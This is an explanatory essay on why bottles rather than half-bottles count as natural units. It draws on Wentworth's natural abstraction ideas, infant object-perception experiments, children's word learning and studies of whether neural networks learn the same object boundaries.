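A good boundary at one scale may be hard to find at another. In a conversation published by Thoughtforms Life, the biologist Michael Levin says that "being an object or not is a relational thing", because something can be an object to one observer and not to another. The speakers recall a science-fiction story about aliens so dense that they don't notice human beings, who seem to them too diffuse to be objects.

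If we can measure the position of each part of the toy bottle only to within 10 millimetres, the information that its halves share falls from 3.82 bits to 0.73, and at 100 millimetres to about 0.001. At that resolution, the bottle still scores better than its left half, but the difference is so small that tracking either would be pointless. It would make more sense to track a crate of bottles or the lorry that carries it.

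Very fine resolution causes the opposite problem. At the scale of atoms, there is no exact fact about which atoms belong to the bottle, because some are coming loose and others have just stuck to it. Countless slightly different collections of atoms seem to qualify equally well as the bottle, which philosophers call the problem of the many. If the doubtful atoms form a single layer on each of the inner and outer surfaces, they make up about two in every million of the bottle's atoms.

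This matters little for natural units. Choosing among these collections would shift the bottle's average position by less than a tenth of a micrometre, and all of them would give practically the same pose. We therefore don't need to identify one exact set of atoms, as long as we ask about movements much larger than that. Someone studying how the surface wears away would need a different account, because the doubtful atoms would be the whole subject.

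### If we knew the path of every atom

All the amounts of information above depend on uncertainty. If we knew the path of every atom, the mutual information across every boundary would be zero, so we couldn't use it to distinguish the bottle from its left half.

In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Wentworth why anyone in the world would be uncertain at all if the laws of physics are deterministic. Wentworth answered that observers are part of the world and can record very little of it. Many different states of a billiard table look the same to someone with a ruler, who can't tell whether a ball is a nanometre to one side. Each collision roughly doubles the error, so after 24 collisions an error of one nanometre has grown to more than a centimetre.

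Filan objected that chaos should make observers better informed, because small differences in the past have large effects on everything later, including observers. Wentworth replied that our observations depend on more and more detail over time, but their capacity to record it doesn't grow. Suppose we can read ten binary digits of a system's state. One step later those ten digits depend on eleven of the original ones, and after a hundred steps they depend on 110, which is too many for ten digits to store. Similarly, the atoms in one person's body can't encode the state of all the other atoms in the universe, unless that state is extraordinarily simple.

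*The Plan* relies on the same answer when it claims that quantities such as the total energy summarise a gas for any observer, even a superintelligence. An observer may want to know where one particular molecule will be, but can't find out without measuring the gas precisely enough.

This accounts for every observer that could actually exist, but it implies that a being with complete knowledge would have no use for the concept of a bottle. Wentworth has said he isn't fully satisfied with that, since even a superintelligence that knew every molecule of a flower should still be able to use the concept of a flower.

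The calculation can still be done if its probabilities represent frequencies instead of ignorance. Someone who knew the bottle's whole history could list the positions of its parts at every second of a day and calculate how closely they varied together. The halves would share several bits of information even though that person knew every position. But the result would depend on the day. If nobody touched the bottle, its parts would hardly vary, and the list would contain almost no evidence that they move together.

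Wentworth's other suggestion is to ask what would change if someone intervened, a test that works even for a bottle nobody ever touches. If a 25-gram bottle on a frictionless surface is pushed on its left half with a force of 0.1 newtons, aimed at the bottle's centre of mass, it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared. Someone who modelled the left half as a separate 12.5-gram object would predict 8, twice the true value. Knowing where every atom is now would not correct this mistake, because the mistake is about what the push would do.

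When we test for an object by pushing one part, we also have to look soon after the push and ignore tiny effects. Otherwise the balls on the billiard table would count as one object, because nudging one by a nanometre would eventually change where all the others went. These limits are easy to set for a bottle, because its wall stops flexing within a few hundredths of a second, and from then on both halves move by the same visible amount.

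## Where people and neural networks draw the boundaries

If coupling makes a chunk a natural unit, learners should group whatever moves together, and they shouldn't treat the left half of a bottle as an object unless it can move without the right half. Both predictions could easily be false, because a learner might instead group surfaces that have the same colour or whose edges line up.

Adults are poor subjects for testing how people divide a scene into objects because they already know so many kinds of object. Someone who has seen other cellos can fill in the part of a cello hidden behind its player, whether or not anything moves. Spelke (1990) points out in *Principles of Object Perception* that infants don't yet know most kinds of object, so such knowledge doesn't obscure how they divide up a scene.

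### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, showed four-month-olds a black rod 53 centimetres long, with a wooden block hiding its middle. The rod slid from side to side, so its two visible ends moved together. The experimenters repeated the display until an infant looked at it for only half as long as at first. They then took the block away and showed the infant, in turn, a complete rod and a rod with a 10-centimetre gap. Infants usually look longer at what is new, so an infant who had seen the two ends as one rod should look longer at the broken one.

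The table shows how many seconds longer infants looked at the first showing of each test rod than at the last showing of the original display. Each row is the average for 16 infants.

| Original display | Complete rod (seconds) | Broken rod (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends move together behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top end moves | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| The rod stands still behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
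| A complete rod stands still in front of the block | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| A broken rod stands still in front of the block | 2.1 | −2.0 |

Infants who had watched both ends move together treated the broken rod as new and the complete rod as familiar. Infants who had watched a still rod behind the block showed no clear preference, although its ends matched in colour and texture and were aligned. The last two rows show that infants of this age can tell the two test rods apart.

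The infants had looked at the still rod, not just the block, and had noticed how much of the rod was visible. In another experiment, infants who had seen the still rod looked longer at two short end pieces with a much larger gap between them than at a complete rod. However, they seemed to have no definite expectation about what was behind the block.

The groups were small, and most of the effect of movement came from the first pair of test showings. On the second pair, the infants who had seen the moving rod showed no reliable preference. Even so, the experiment comes close to testing whether infants treat arbitrary parts as objects. The block left two pieces of the rod in view, and infants could have treated each as a separate object, but they apparently didn't when the pieces moved together. The experiment doesn't show whether an infant who sees a whole rod also picks out its top half.

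### What infants count as moving together

The direction of movement doesn't seem to matter. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth* (Kellman, Spelke and Short, 1986) reports the same effect when the rod moved up and down or towards and away from the infant. The pieces don't have to match either. Johnson and Náñez (1995) describe infants joining a piece of rod to an irregularly shaped object when the two moved together. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the effect depends on the object really moving, not just on its image moving across the eye.

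Infants can also detect shared movement by touch. Streri and Spelke (1989), in *Effects of Motion and Figural Goodness on Haptic Object Perception in Infancy*, gave four-month-olds two rings to hold out of sight, one in each hand. The rings moved rigidly together. The infants were then shown connected and separate rings, and their looking times suggested that they had felt a single object, even when the rings they held differed in material, weight, texture and shape.

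By the comparison test, two bottles taped tightly together are one unit, although any adult would count two. Young infants' perception seems to match the test. According to Streri and colleagues (1993), in *Modality specific and amodal aspects of object perception*, infants of three to five months see two touching objects as one if they move rigidly together. Von Hofsten and Spelke (1985), in *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy*, found that five-month-olds reached mainly for groups of surfaces that belonged together, rather than for whichever surface was nearest, smallest or moving.

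People begin to use appearance later. *Gestalt relations and object perception* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1993) concludes that young infants don't use similar colours, smoothly continuing edges or simple shapes to find the boundary between two touching objects. Adults use all of these cues, and would usually see a red object touching a blue one as two objects.

Spelke summarised the early findings in four principles. Cohesion means that a path along an object's surface connects any two points on it. Boundedness is the converse, that any two points connected this way belong to the same object. Rigidity means that objects keep their shape as they move, and no action at a distance means that objects affect each other's movements only by touching. Spelke (1994) also describes a principle of continuity, that a moving object follows exactly one connected path through space and time.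 The left half of a bottle satisfies cohesion but not boundedness, because a path along the plastic leads into the right half. Boundedness therefore excludes the half, much as requiring a complete rigid chunk does, and it also excludes the handle of a mug.

Later work limits these conclusions. Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces, so the ability to see the two ends as one object appears only some time after birth. The width of the block matters as well as movement. *The development of contour processing*, a review, notes that infants see the two ends as one object more readily when the block is narrow.

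Kellman and Spelke suggested that infants might have an inherent conception of what an object is. Fränken, Lucas and colleagues, in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, doubt that such a conception is necessary. They gave a general-purpose learning system ten frames from each of eight simple animations, and it searched for short programs that explained them. It found programs for objects that move rigidly, objects that persist while hidden, and a block that melts. But its basic operations already included shifting a whole patch of the image sideways, so it didn't have to discover rigid movement from scratch.

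People's principles for picking out objects could be built in or learned. The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with either view, since evolution and individual learning can both fit a mind to the world. But a built-in principle might also reflect what human hands can grasp, and other minds would then be less likely to share it.

### Sawdust, paste and broken forks

Coupling also predicts that people will treat a solid differently from a paste. A solid keeps its shape, so its shape today helps predict what it will look like tomorrow, but a paste changes shape whenever something presses on it. Rips and Hespos (2015), in *Divisions of the Physical World*, report that even infants can keep track of up to three hidden solid objects but lose count of piles of sand.

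The same review describes how people extend a new word to other things. In 1991 experiments by Soja, Carey and Spelke, children heard an unfamiliar word, such as "blicket", for a T-shaped brass plumbing joint and then had to find another blicket. They tended to choose a plastic joint of the same shape over three irregular pieces of brass. If the first blicket was a heap of sawdust, they tended to choose three differently shaped portions of sawdust over a similar heap of orzo, a small pasta. Experiments with shaving cream and frosting show the same overall pattern in two-year-olds and adults, though the results vary a good deal. Adults and four-year-olds also tend to call a square piece of wood "a square" but a square of peanut butter "peanut butter".

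This fits the prediction, but an understanding of coupling isn't the only possible explanation. Colunga and Smith trained a small neural network on categories like those named by children's first nouns, in which solid things usually share a shape and soft things a material. The network then extended new words as children do. Rips and Hespos reply that a learned association can't fully explain the distinction between objects and substances, since people know that a jellyfish is an object though it is soft, and that silver is a substance though it is solid. Solidity also doesn't always lead people to extend a word by shape. In one experiment, adults who heard a new word for a shapeless solid lump were about equally likely to extend it by shape and by material.

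Broken objects show how children's units differ from adults' kinds. Shipley and Shepperson showed three- and four-year-olds three whole forks and a fourth in two separate pieces. When asked to count the forks, most children said five. That is a reasonable answer in terms of coupling, because five things on the table can move separately. The children's mistake was to call each piece a fork. They do better when a detached piece has its own name, and four-year-olds don't count a loose wheel as a bicycle.

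According to Rips and Hespos, it was still unknown in 2015 whether children would count an arbitrary attached part, such as a section of a bicycle's frame, as a bicycle. That question is about kinds, but the fork experiment also gives indirect evidence about units. Children answered the same way when asked to count the "things". If they had counted the two halves of every intact fork, they would have reached at least eight. This evidence is weak, because a child who noticed the halves might still have left them out to avoid counting the same metal twice. Children also pick out some attached parts when asked. For example, three-year-olds can correctly count the feet on toy animals.

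### Learning a word from a few examples

A child who sees a bottle as one thing still has to learn which word goes with it. A few examples are enough, so the child must already have a short list of candidate meanings that is much the same as other people's. In *The "Minimal Latents" Approach to Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth suggests that this list comes partly from innate tendencies and partly from observing the world without labels. He adds that dogs and neural networks can also learn to match human words. They need more examples than a child does, but far fewer than it would take to rule out every other possible rule for applying a word. He concludes that a wide variety of minds share roughly the same candidate meanings.

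The toy bottle's eight parts form 255 groups, counting single parts and the whole bottle. A child who considered every group an equally likely meaning of a word would need about eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions to identify the right one. Children don't ask such questions, and nobody teaches them the word by pointing to seven of the eight parts.

A commenter objected that a learner's design excludes most possible rules before the learner has observed anything. A network with a trillion 64-bit parameters can represent at most 2 to the power of 64 trillion rules, a vanishingly small fraction of the possible ones. The fraction would be just as small for a badly designed network of the same size, so the number of excluded rules is little evidence that the remaining ones match the structure of the world. But three labelled examples supply at most 3 bits, and choosing among the network's rules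 could take up to 64 trillion, so unlabelled experience or a more specific built-in bias must still supply much of the information.

Wentworth explains one way unlabelled experience helps a child learn words. Most scenes contain no apple, so a child who has noticed this can guess what "apple" means when a parent says it with one in view. Rarity helps the child choose between the apple and the wall behind it, but not between a bottle and its left half, because every scene that contains one contains the other. Something else has to rule out the half, and a good candidate is the fact that the two halves move together.

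The obvious objection to the argument is that people agree because they have similar brains. Another commenter cites a study in which third-trimester fetuses turned towards upright face-like patterns more than towards inverted ones. That preference can't depend on experience after birth, and it may have more to do with human needs than with how matter is coupled. Wentworth appeals to dogs and neural networks to answer this kind of objection, but neither is fully independent of people. Dogs have eyes and bodies much like ours and have lived alongside us for thousands of years, and networks that learn human words learn them from examples that people chose.

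The psychologist Ellen Markman and others argued that children assume a new word names a whole object, not a part or property of it. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) shows how a learner could generalise from just a few examples by combining their pattern with prior knowledge of plausible meanings. This account takes the plausible meanings as given, so it doesn't explain why they include bottles but not left halves of bottles.

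Aslin and Wang (2021) discuss a simpler explanation of the preference: children hear words for properties less often than words for everyday objects. *What does it take to learn a word* similarly favours general learning processes over constraints specific to words. Word frequency could explain why a child guesses that a new word means "bottle" rather than "red". But the adults the child hears already prefer to talk about whole objects, and that preference also needs explaining.

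### Networks that predict movement

Researchers can test the prediction on neural networks instead of people, provided that the training data doesn't mark where the objects are. Some designers build the idea of an object into the network. In Slot Attention (2020), several "slots" compete to represent the objects in an image, and the network adds up their contributions to reconstruct the image.

In *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (2024), Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested whether networks without slots would still separate objects. They trained the networks on videos of interacting objects, from simple blocks to realistic simulated solids. One network learned to predict its own internal description of the next frame. Another saw only single frames and learned to recognise altered copies of the same frame. They then changed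 one object in a scene, recorded how each network's internal description changed, and trained a simple classifier to identify the object from that change.

For the network that predicted the next frame, the classifier was right nearly 100 per cent of the time on the simplest videos and about 70 per cent on the harder ones. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time with four objects and 20 per cent with five. For the network trained on single frames, the classifier did little better than chance. This difference resembles the one between the moving and the still rod, although a four-month-old has already spent months watching things move.

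The network's descriptions of different objects still overlapped. For example, rotating one object changed the description in a similar way to rotating another. Saanum and colleagues suggest this overlap may help a network apply what it has learned about one object to others.

These results support the first prediction, that learners group what moves together, but they can't be used to test the second, because the researchers only changed whole objects. If a block never moves without its left half, a classifier that detects changes to the block will detect changes to the left half equally well.

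In a 2025 study, Rahul Venkatesh and colleagues trained a network called SpelkeNet to predict how things in an image might move. They then simulated pokes at various points in the image and grouped the places that SpelkeNet predicted would move together. On a benchmark of such groups, it did better than Segment Anything, a system trained on ready-made outlines. A system that drew its outline down the middle of a bottle would do badly on this benchmark. But the benchmark defines an object as what moves together, so a good score shows that the network has learned which parts move together. It doesn't show that the network uses whole objects in its own calculations.

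To test whether a network stores one position for a whole bottle or one for each half, one could change a stored position and look at the network's next prediction. If it stores a single position, both halves should move. If it stores one for each half, changing one of them should make the network predict that the halves separate. None of the studies above includes this test, so the evidence doesn't yet show whether networks represent whole objects or arbitrary halves.

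### Would different networks agree?

The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires different networks to find the same units. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* tries to explain why they might by appealing to the structure of minds, specifically the interfaces through which one part of a network passes information to another.

*Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* starts with two electronic components in a row. A training process adjusts them until the pair outputs 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1. In a reliable system, each component should accept imprecise inputs and produce more precise outputs, so that errors don't build up.

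A simple count shows why training might favour such interfaces. Suppose the wire between the components can carry ten voltage levels, and the second component is a list that gives an output of 0 or 1 for each level. If the first component always uses one exact level for 0 and another for 1, only two entries in the list matter. The other eight can be anything, so 2⁸ = 256 lists work. If the first component is less precise and spreads each signal over three levels, six entries matter and only 2⁴ = 16 lists work. Precise signals therefore leave 16 times as many working designs for the second component, and with ten such wires the ratio would be about a trillion. If training were a roughly random choice among working designs, the result would almost always have precise signals.

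But the count doesn't favour any particular pair of levels. There are 90 ways to assign one level to 0 and a different one to 1, and each allows the same 256 lists. Two training runs would probably end up with different levels, so their interfaces would match only after translation. To explain why bottles are natural units, the argument would also have to show that most successful networks pass on one position for a bottle instead of one for each half. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* makes the related prediction that trained models consist of specialised modules that exchange messages in consistent formats. If they do, researchers could look for the bottle's position in those messages.

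The evidence that different networks learn the same features is strongest for simple visual ones. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described detectors for edges and curves in networks of several designs, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal, and they found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Edge detectors are useful for almost any photograph, so finding them in many networks is only weak evidence that networks would agree about objects such as bottles.

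In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a single statistical model of reality. They measured agreement by checking whether two networks represent the same items as most similar to one another. Agreement between language and vision models rose as the models improved, but reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

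This measure compares whole pictures and descriptions, so it is better evidence about kinds than about units. Two networks might both treat a picture of a bottle as similar to a picture of a jar without identifying the boundaries of either object. Even perfect agreement on the measure would therefore not establish whether the networks treat a bottle, but not its left half, as a unit.

Critics also point out that people made the data. People usually photograph whole bottles and caption the pictures "bottle". A network could learn from such pictures that bottles are units without learning anything about what happens when someone pushes one. Adding satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them.

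The objection is weaker against the infant experiments and against networks that learn from movement without captions. But the researchers who made the videos for Saanum and colleagues' networks had already decided which things would move together. A stronger test would use recordings of ordinary places where nobody had chosen the objects, made with a camera that didn't follow what interests people.
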